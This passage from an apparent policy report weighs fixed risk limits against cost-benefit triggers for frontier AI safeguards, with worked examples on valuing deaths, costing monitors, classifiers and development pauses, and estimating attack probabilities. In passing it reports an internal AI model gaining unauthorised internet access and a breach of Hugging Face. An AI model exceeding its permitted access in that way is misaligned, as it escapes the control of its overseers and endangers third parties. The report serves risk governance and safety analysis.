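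| 0.05% | 0.015% | $5.70 | Do not adopt | Adopt |
| 0.2% | 0.06% | $1.40 | Do not adopt | Adopt; the ceiling requires it |
| 1% | 0.3% | $0.29 | Adopt and release | Adopt, but do not release without more mitigation |

In the last row, adding the laboratory inspections would not be enough, because a total effect of 0.8 still leaves 0.2 per cent. The developer would have to reach an effect of 0.9 or withhold the model.

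The result in the second row depends on F. The package would cost 5.7 times the harm it prevents, so it is required if F is 10 but not if F is 3. In its chemical guidance, HSE assumed that F would rise with the risk, from at least 1 to perhaps 10 near the ceiling, but conceded that nobody knew how it should rise in between. Anyone who adopts the combined rule for AI should therefore publish both the ceiling and how F changes with the risk, because otherwise the dispute about the trigger will become a dispute about F.

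In Britain, HSE also expects operators to follow recognised good practice whatever their own risk calculations show, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, does not consider whether an operator can afford a measure. On the same principles, an AI developer couldn't drop a standard safeguard by producing a low estimate of p, and a start-up with a dangerous model would have to provide the same protection as a large company.

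### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, considered how developers could use risk limits while their risk estimates remain unreliable. One option is to apply the limit directly, by estimating the risk before a release and comparing it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again. Most other industries use limits this way. Crossing a limit could stop the release automatically, or it could only require the developer to run more tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

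The other option is to use the limit indirectly. The developer sets the limit, maps the ways a model could cause the harm, and works out what level of capability would push the risk past the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and staff can then test for the capability without estimating the risk again each time. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to judge whether plants need new general requirements.

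Koessler and colleagues favour risk limits partly because they concern harm to society directly, whereas compute and capabilities are only proxies for it. Limits also put different dangers in the same units, so a company can see whether it is accepting ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from pathogens, although risk estimates alone would show that too. A limit set beforehand gives a company less room to ignore an estimate, or to decide after seeing it that the risk is acceptable. Because a limit leaves the choice of safeguards open, regulators avoid requiring measures that may soon be out of date.

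Koessler and colleagues' main argument against a fixed limit is that risk is extremely hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about attackers and weak points in society. A general-purpose model has more effects than anyone can foresee, so a regulator would have to specify which ones count. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate each step of an attack, so that no one can easily steer the overall estimate. People also disagree about how to value lives and how cautious to be.

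They conclude that risk limits should inform capability thresholds, and may inform individual release decisions, but should not determine either until estimates improve. They reason that capability test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. This is sensible, but they would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. A company under pressure can usually find one of those reasons, so it should at least have to publish the estimate it is overriding.

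*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes recent proposals to strengthen the link between capability and risk, including quantitative risk tiers and detailed models of harm scenarios. It also points out that frameworks tend to accept or reject each risk separately, with no stated way to judge the total. American rocket regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A developer with separate limits for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control would likewise need to add them up.

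### Testing the arguments for and against a limit

Under a pure cost comparison, a large enough gain for a model's customers can justify any risk to strangers. Many of the people a biological attack would kill have never used the model and had no say in its release. A limit caps the risk that others can impose on them, and HSE's stricter figure for the public rests on the same reasoning. But lack of consent supports having a limit better than it supports any particular figure, since no figure above zero would have everyone's agreement. Delaying a release can also harm people without their consent, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model would have helped to find.

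The argument from commercial pressure is stronger, because the mitigation cost C includes forgone benefits, and a developer can raise p* by claiming larger ones. If it decided that the package would cost the country $20 billion a year in lost technological advantage, p* would rise to about 29 per cent. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies already use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards. Under a fixed limit, claiming larger benefits would not change whether the mitigations were required.

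However, a developer can rewrite its own limit. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without clear justification. A limit gives much better protection when someone other than the developer controls changes to it. Even then, the developer can argue for a lower estimate of p.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should consider benefits when they choose a fixed limit, even if they disregard them when applying it. This is their answer to critics who object that fixed limits ignore benefits. On this view, a limit is a cost-benefit judgement made once, for a whole class of activities, before anyone has a product to sell. The drawback is that it leads to some bad decisions in cases close to the limit. A regulator with a ceiling of 0.1 per cent on added risk would block a model that added 0.11 per cent, even if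 the model also greatly sped up vaccine research.

Shipping regulators explicitly accounted for benefits when they set their risk limit. They calculated the ratio of risk to benefit in aviation, using airline revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. This would work less well for AI, because companies' revenue may not reflect the value of benefits such as a fundamental scientific discovery.

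The objection that nobody can measure compliance applies to both rules. A fixed limit requires an estimate of p, and a cost comparison requires the same estimate plus r, L and C. Aviation regulators cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours, which would take about 114,000 years, so they rely on analysis of how its parts fail. AI developers have no comparable data on attackers. Compliance does become harder to show as the limit gets stricter, because showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes better evidence than showing that it is below 1 in 350. A regulator who wants a very low limit should therefore say what evidence would be enough to show that a developer has met it.

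### Critics and developers on weighing benefits

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025 and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it. They write that NASA, by contrast, frequently publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, but its authors speak only for themselves.

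They also object that developers list the dangers they can foresee and treat everything else as negligible. Mature industries assume they have missed some dangers and add a margin for them. By this reasoning, a developer that estimates p from one well-studied attack route should add an allowance for routes it has not thought of, even if the allowance is a guess. Some of the five frameworks have since changed.

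Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military AI, accuse developers of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. In other industries, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that a system meets a target already set elsewhere. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set the target. They also hold that engineers can judge safety only for a specified use. That is a good reason to set limits for a targeting system or a power station, but it gives less guidance on a general chatbot, because the developer cannot specify in advance how strangers might use or misuse it.

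Developers want to count benefits because the same ability often serves both legitimate users and attackers. A model that helps chemists design medicines may also help someone design a poison. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta assesses benefits alongside risks, and Anthropic's 2025 policy weighed risks and benefits when defining its deployment standards. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify.

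The two sides are closer on principle than they seem. Collman and colleagues say that a developer should halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. They expect an honest calculation to show that the companies fail this test, and they want to see the figures. A developer that uses benefits to justify a risk should publish its estimates of both so that outsiders can check the comparison.

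### Who may choose the number

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, because most of the people harmed are outside the company, which has an incentive to be lenient. Khlaaf and Myers West go further, drawing on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with quantifying the risk. He proposed figures for nuclear power, with an upper bound of a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death per person, but he expected public institutions to decide what was acceptable.

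HSE's bands originated in the Sizewell B public inquiry, which recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The resulting document, now available from ONR, is written plainly for general readers and warns that the same limits do not suit every industry.

Public involvement can also change the answer. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, safety officials then consulted on licensing adventure centres, even though the past risk of death was low and such licences were normally for dangerous work like making explosives. The public wanted licensing anyway because people expect a very high standard of care from those who look after children, which a calculation of p × L would not have revealed.

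The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies choose between a cost comparison and a fixed limit, but those that sign it must set out and justify their criteria for accepting each systemic risk. They normally use measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The criteria must include a safety margin for dangers that testing may miss, abilities that emerge later and safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or holding back the model.

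In the running example, a developer that thought its estimate of p might be three times too low could act at about 0.1 per cent instead of 0.29 per cent. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often leave out this kind of safety margin.

The code sets no maximum probability or size of harm, so two companies could sign it, accept risks that differ tenfold, and each offer a reasoned justification. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers have to meet it. Until a public body sets a limit for AI, a developer that sets its own can at least publish the figure and its reasons before it knows which of its models would exceed it.

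## Valuing the harm and costing the mitigation

A developer needs figures for L, C and r whether it uses a cost comparison alone or combines it with a fixed limit. The running example used invented figures of $100 billion, $200 million and 70 per cent. In practice, L is fairly straightforward to estimate once the developer has defined the harm. C takes more work because companies rarely put a price on their safeguards, and r is the hardest to estimate.

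### From deaths to dollars

"A biological attack" could mean five deaths or five million, so the developer has to say what happens, to whom and over what period. If it defines the harm as "at least 1,000 deaths", L is the average loss across all attacks of that size or larger. A few extreme cases may raise that average far above the minimum.

American agencies convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death that add up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure, for a base year of 2025. The department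 adjusts the figure for prices and real incomes, and the 2012 figure was $9.1 million. An analyst who used the 2012 figure today would set p* more than 50 per cent too high.

At $14.2 million a life, the $100 billion loss in the running example equals about 7,000 deaths. The table shows how p* changes with the death toll if the package still costs $200 million and prevents 70 per cent of attacks.

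| Deaths in the attack | Loss from deaths alone | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $710 million | 40% |
| 1,000 | $14.2 billion | 2% |
| 7,000 | $99 billion | 0.29% |
| 100,000 | $1.4 trillion | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| 1.3 million, the US toll from Covid-19 | $18 trillion | 0.0015%, or 1 in 65,000 |

L should also include injuries, medical care and the economic damage to survivors, but not the victims' lost earnings, because the value people place on their own survival already includes those earnings.

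Economists disagree about whether all deaths should count equally. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt Law School, who saw "no sound rationale" for the approach. For a pathogen that killed only children, doubling the value would halve p*.

Disagreements about extreme risks are much larger. Richard Posner, an American judge, valued a life at $50,000 when he considered the tiny chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the same danger, uses $5 million and argues that a life is worth the same however improbable its loss. For a world population of six billion, the higher value raises L from $300 trillion to $30 quadrillion and lowers p* by a factor of 100. The article's argument is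 better, because p already accounts for the low probability, and reducing the value of a life would count it twice. Still, the standard figure comes from what people pay to avoid small, everyday risks, and nobody has observed what they would pay to avoid the end of the world.

*The Black Hole Case* also values future people, at $129,000 for each year of life. With a constant population, that adds $774 trillion for every year the Earth has left. Over a long enough future, almost any probability would justify almost any cost. A developer that wants a trigger people can agree on should therefore first calculate the harm counting only people now alive.

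### Jones's calculation

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes this approach and still arrives at very large sums. Jones, an economist at Stanford, values an American life at about $10 million, so someone facing a 1 per cent risk of death should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid it. That is more than a year's US output per head, which is about $86,000 according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Using the Department of Transportation's current value for a life raises the amount to $142,000.

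The $100,000 is a single payment to protect all the years a person has left. If the danger comes once, within the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income each year could be appropriate. That is the price of removing the risk completely, so he then adjusts for how well the spending works.

In his baseline model, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. With a value of life of $5 million, the best annual spending falls to 8.3 per cent of output. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, it falls to 5.9 per cent.

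Jones also derives the risk below which society should spend nothing, which is in effect a break-even probability for the whole economy. In the baseline, people would give up 0.6 years of output to eliminate the removable risk. He multiplies this by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and the number of years (10) to get 3, and spending is worthwhile whenever the result is above 1. The result is proportional to the risk, so the first dollar breaks even at a risk of about a third of 1 per cent over the decade.

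Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. He told Gilson that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its output, more than $310 billion a year, and that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

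The average depends heavily on the ranges he chose. He had no data on how much existential risk a dollar removes, so he assumed that effectiveness was equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to almost complete. His calculation is a strong argument that L can justify expensive mitigations if they work, but a developer can't use it to tell whether a particular mitigation works.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a similar gap. In their model, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even on one of the lowest estimates of that risk among AI experts. The model assumes that this payment removes the risk entirely. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society underinvests colossally in AI safety, but that conclusion also requires evidence of what the money can achieve today.

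### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

Critics of Jones's argument point out that some charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000. In the running example, if the model raises the annual chance of an attack that kills 7,000 people by 1 percentage point, the $200 million package prevents 49 expected deaths a year, at about $4 million each. The same money might save 40,000 people if it went to those charities.

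This is a good objection when someone has a fixed sum to divide, such as a foundation choosing between malaria prevention and AI safety research. It has little bearing on whether a developer should adopt the package. A developer that dropped its classifiers would probably spend the savings on more computing or return them to shareholders. Even if it promised to donate every dollar, it would endanger some people to help others. People living near a chemical plant would not let the owner remove a safety valve and give the savings to charity. The objection would also rule out most American road-safety rules, which regulators assess using a value of $14.2 million per life.

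The comparison is useful for deciding how to spend a safety budget. A developer choosing between two safeguards against the same attack should prefer the one that prevents more expected deaths per dollar.

### Who bears the loss

Most of the $100 billion would fall on people with no stake in the developer. Suppose the company would lose $5 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and market value. Its private break-even probability would be $200 million / (0.7 × $5 billion), or 5.7 per cent a year, twenty times society's 0.29 per cent. At any probability between the two, the package would benefit the public but lose money for the company. The gap widens with the size of the disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

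Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. Jones considers the externalities of AI development huge and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND, is more optimistic about companies' own incentives. He argues that firms that manage AI risk well may overtake faster rivals because they lose less of their gains to accidents. This is plausible for the incidents he considers, which cost from millions to billions of dollars and often harm the firm using the AI, but less so for a rare attack on outsiders that most companies would never experience.

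C also depends on whose costs are counted. When a customer moves to a rival, the developer loses the sale, but society loses little because the customer still gets the service. Wrongful refusals cost society more than they cost the developer, because customers bear most of the cost. A trigger meant to protect the public should use society's figures for both C and L, since dividing the developer's private cost by society's loss gives a number that is wrong for both the developer and society.

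### What safeguards and pauses cost

One of the few concrete figures comes from OpenAI, whose monitoring system uses roughly 20 per cent extra computing, according to Constantin. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In August 2026, OpenAI made it mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as one called Sol.

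The yearly cost of monitoring is the percentage overhead multiplied by the computing bill. If the monitored work would otherwise need $1 billion of computing a year, a 20 per cent overhead would cost $200 million. If monitoring instead takes a fifth of all the hardware, as Constantin also describes it, the company needs 25 per cent more hardware to do the same work. If it cannot buy more chips, the cost is the value of the work it gives up, which could be well above the price of the computing.

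Misuse classifiers also need computing power, and they block some legitimate requests. Suppose the invented developer answers 200 billion queries a year and wrongly refuses 1 in 10,000, and that each wrongful refusal wastes $2 of someone's time. That is 20 million wrongful refusals a year, at a total cost of $40 million. But if most of them fall on a few thousand biologists, some may give up using the model for their research, and $2 per refusal would be far too low an estimate.

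Staff are another cost. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 others are following. Assuming each engineer costs $1 million a year, 150 would cost $150 million a year.

Companies describe the cost of pauses but do not quantify it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks in August. In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal model gained unauthorised access to the internet, Business Standard reported. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no amount.

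Anthropic has held models back several times. In February 2025 it delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week while staff tested whether it could help make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). The delay gave the company information that could have changed its decision, but staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

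On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable.

Outsiders can check little of this. Companies have a reason to emphasise their sacrifices when asking for legislation that would bind their rivals, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. Anthropic's investor prospectus is somewhat better evidence, because false statements there carry legal risk. In it, the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and warned that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

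### Estimating the cost of a delay

A company keeps selling its existing models during a delay, so multiplying its revenue by the length of the delay overstates the cost. Anthropic, for example, released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before it announced its delay. A developer with revenue of $52 billion a year takes in $1 billion a week, which would put the cost of a six-week delay at $6 billion. That figure would be roughly right only if the company had nothing to sell for six weeks, still paid all its costs and never recovered the sales.

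A better estimate starts with the extra profit the new model would have earned during the time lost, which may be shorter than the announced delay. Anthropic, for example, is continuing smaller-scale research, which UA.News reports will make up some of the lost time. The developer then has to add any lasting loss of customers, since a company that loses its lead may lose some of them permanently. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

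The figures below are invented. They assume that continued research makes up two of the six weeks.

| Item | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from new business, $100 million a week for four weeks | $400 million | $400 million |
| Value to users beyond what they pay, $150 million a week for four weeks | None | $600 million |
| Profit from customers who move to rivals | $260 million | None |
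| Hardware left idle | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total | $760 million | $1.1 billion |

If the delay gave the developer time to remove 30 per cent of the added probability of a $100 billion attack, it would break even for society at an added probability of 3.7 per cent. With the $6 billion estimate of the delay's cost, the break-even probability would be 20 per cent. These probabilities cover the model's whole time in service, because the developer pays for the delay only once.

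The value to users can be much larger than in this table. For instance, if the delay holds up a life-saving drug, C should include the resulting deaths, valued at the same $14.2 million each as in L.

Share prices are a poor guide to the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI. But the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy its shares, according to Tech Trenches. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

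The 14-day wait is probably much less burdensome, because Anthropic can still use its older models and safety research is exempt. If the new model would have sped up capability research by 10 per cent, the wait would delay that research by about a day and a half. But its effect is also small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. In a scenario he considers, AI needs only six more generations to reach a dangerous level, and the waits would add up to 84 days.

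### Estimating how much a safeguard removes

Developers look for weaknesses in safeguards through red-teaming, where they ask people to try to bypass them, and bug bounties, where they pay outsiders who succeed. The number of attempts that get through is only indirect evidence about r, the share of the added probability of harm that the safeguard removes.

The share of attempts that classifiers block can differ greatly from the share of attackers they stop. Suppose classifiers block 95 per cent of attempts, and one success gives an attacker everything they need. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once, so the classifiers stop only 36 per cent of such attackers. They stop a larger share if the developer bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, or if the attacker needs help with many separate steps.

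Attackers also differ in skill. In the running example, suppose amateurs account for 80 per cent of the added probability and experts for the rest. If the package stops 80 per cent of the amateurs and 30 per cent of the experts, r is (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.3), or 0.7. If experts accounted for most of the risk, the same package would have a much lower r. A developer should therefore recruit testers who resemble the attackers it worries about, and report their results by skill level.

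If 300 independent attempts to break a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a safeguard is strong if few people tried for it or the reward was small. If someone does claim the bounty, the developer learns roughly how much effort a break takes, and r then depends on whether the developer fixes the weakness before others find it. Another approach is to ask forecasters how far safeguards would lower the risk.

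OpenAI publishes reports on its safeguards, but the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for protection against misuse. A developer could address this by publishing the minimum r it requires, the attackers it considers and how it tests.

### When rivals have no safeguards

A safeguard prevents less harm if the people it blocks can get the same help elsewhere. If half the attackers the package stops succeed with a rival's unprotected model instead, its effect falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and p* doubles.

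| Blocked attackers who succeed with a rival's model | Effect of the package | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.29% |
| Half | 0.35 | 0.57% |
| Nine in ten | 0.07 | 2.9% |

A developer should make this correction only once. If it measures p against a world that includes the rival's model, p already excludes the attacks that would happen anyway, and r should stay at 0.7. If it uses an older baseline, as Anthropic does for novel weapons, p still includes those attacks and r has to fall.

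Delays have a similar limit. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development. WPXI quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both are right, a delay by American companies alone could remove only a small part of the risk before others caught up. Lifland therefore wants an international agreement. He would also pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If that persuaded China, the pause would reduce risk by much more than the lost months alone would.

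### Commitments that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks make their commitments depend on what competitors do. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

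The case for these clauses follows from the table above, since a company that withholds a model while a rival sells an equally dangerous one gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. It may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. OpenAI argues that shared standards are needed to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, and says it often makes safety decisions without knowing what other developers are doing.

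The main danger is that every company waits for the others. Suppose two companies sell identical models that each add 0.4 per cent a year to the chance of a $100 billion attack, and each can adopt the $200 million package. Assume also that anyone who can defeat one company's package can defeat the other's.

| Who adopts the package | Total cost per year | Expected harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
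| Neither | None | None |
| One developer, with half its blocked attackers succeeding elsewhere | $200 million | $140 million |
| Both | $400 million | $560 million |

Acting is clearly worthwhile if both companies do it, but costs more than it saves if only one does. If each company makes its safeguards conditional on the other's, both can stay in the first row, each citing the other as the reason. Each company also bears only a small part of the harm, which further weakens its incentive to act. Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma to Gilson in which each developer thinks, "Even if I slow down, whatever happens is going to happen."

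Tech Trenches similarly criticizes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because the company would not have to keep it as long as one rival refused. The delay announced in November does not depend on rivals, but Anthropic alone decides when it has made enough progress to end it.

A conditional clause gives a company another way to loosen its own rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. It had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. Outsiders can compare two versions of a published policy, but they would find it much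 harder to check a company's private judgement that a rival's safeguards are not comparable.

Rivals' conduct also matters for only some harms. If a competitor sells an unprotected model, a developer's misuse classifiers prevent fewer attacks, but monitoring that stops the developer's model from breaking into other companies' computers remains just as useful. OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face would have been just as harmful if its competitors had been careless too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He seems to reject competition as an excuse altogether, which is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of his company's adjustment clause.

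A reasonable clause would therefore apply only to misuse that people could carry out just as easily with a rival's model. The company would publish its evidence that they could, keep the safeguards that still pass the break-even test with the lower r, and restore the others once the rival adopts comparable ones. In the two-developer example, restoring them moves both companies to the last row. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share minimum safety standards. For that to happen, at least one company has to go first, when its own calculation may still show that acting alone isn't worthwhile.

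## Estimating how much a model adds to the probability of harm

The added probability, p, is harder to estimate than the loss, the cost or the effect of a mitigation, because the worst harms have rarely or never happened. Ruling out a yearly probability above the running example's 0.29 per cent trigger, at 95 per cent confidence, would take roughly a thousand years without an attack. Even then, the record would measure only the probability of an attack without the model.

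The other difficulty is that p depends on the baseline, and nobody can observe the same year both with the model and without it.

### Choosing the baseline

OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures how much a model helps with cyberattacks relative to a world "without generative AI". OpenAI's cyber thresholds have no stated baseline, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for minimum thresholds for all developers to share.

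The choice can matter more than anything the developer learns from testing. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1.2 per cent with the hypothetical developer's model on the market. All the figures in this table, including that one, are invented.

| Baseline | Yearly probability without the model | Added probability, p | Against the 0.29% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2% | 1.0 points | Above |
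| Tools available in 2021 | 0.25% | 0.95 points | Above |
| Rivals' current models | 1.0% | 0.2 points | Below |

With the first two baselines, p measures roughly how much risk the whole industry has added, which is what a regulator needs to know. With the last baseline, p measures how much risk this developer adds on its own.

The choice of baseline should not change the decision about the package, provided the developer corrects r for rivals' models where the baseline requires it. If the baseline is a world with rivals' models, the developer's model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk. The package removes 70 per cent of that, which is worth $140 million a year, less than its $200 million cost. If the baseline is a world with no AI, the model adds 1 percentage point, but r falls from 0.7 to 0.14 because eight in ten of the attackers the package blocks would succeed with a rival's model. The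 benefit is again $140 million. A developer that multiplied the 1 point by 0.7 would value the package at $700 million, which would be right only if every rival adopted the same protection.

A fixed baseline avoids risk creep, but it gets harder to test against as it ages because volunteers who search the internet today will come across AI-written pages.

### Building the estimate in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step procedure for turning a vague danger into a yearly figure. The SaferAI team developed the procedure on cyberattacks but also intends it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, counts the 2025 paper among the few publications that serve as a foundation for the field.

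The analyst begins by defining scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists of these produce 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, so Murray and colleagues keep only the plausible ones that have been common or where AI seems likely to help most. They admit that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. Even an incomplete list would be an improvement for many companies, because most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

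In the second step, the analyst breaks each scenario into four quantities: how many people would try, how many times a year each would try, how likely they are to succeed at each stage, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Smaller stages are easier to judge and to match with a test. But if the analyst splits an attack too finely, the breakdown can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate.

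The third step is to estimate what all of these quantities would be without AI, using past incidents where they exist, and to have a specialist review the results. To test the review, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging for cyberattacks, but it comes from only one reviewer in a field with plenty of data.

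The team then picks indicators, measurable results that can stand in for a model's real-world abilities. Uplift studies and expert attempts to elicit harmful behaviour provide richer evidence, but they are expensive and soon out of date, so the team relies on benchmarks. It looks for benchmarks that researchers accept, that have tasks relevant to the attack, and on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

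In the fifth step, experts connect the indicators to the risk. They imagine a model that solves benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty at least 90% of the time, and estimate the probability that an attacker using it would complete each stage. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, and the analyst fills in the values between them. A developer can then score a new model and look up the corresponding probabilities without asking the experts again.

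The last step combines the earlier estimates. In this hypothetical version of the running example, the model attracts more attackers and doubles their chance of success at two of the four stages.

| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per person per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Success at stage 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Success at stage 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Success at stage 3 | 25% | 25% |
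| Success at stage 4 | 10% | 10% |
| Success per attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Yearly probability of an attack | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The added probability, p, is one percentage point. Each attempt is four times as likely to succeed and there are 50% more attempts, so the total risk rises sixfold. Most tests of a model would detect only the change in stages 1 and 2. A developer that ignored the extra attackers would estimate p at 0.6 percentage points.

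### Simulation and its limits

The numbers in such a table are uncertain, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for ranges and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a value for every quantity from one expert's ranges and calculates the resulting risk. Using one expert per run avoids combining one person's optimism about stage 1 with another's pessimism about stage 4. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure.

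The simulation matters because a risk estimate built from everyone's most likely values can be much too low. Suppose the chance of success at stage 4 is probably 5 per cent, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it is 55 per cent. The average is 10 per cent, as in the table. An analyst who used the most likely value would get a p of half a percentage point instead of a full percentage point. The average is the right value to use because the break-even rule compares expected harm with cost.

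The estimate also depends on whether success at one stage is related to success at another. Suppose 10 per cent of attempts succeed at each of two stages. If the two are unrelated, 1 attempt in 100 gets through both, but if one attacker in ten has the skill for both stages and the rest can do neither, 1 in 10 does. Analysts can account for this by estimating how likely an attacker is to complete each stage after completing all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues do this, but they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

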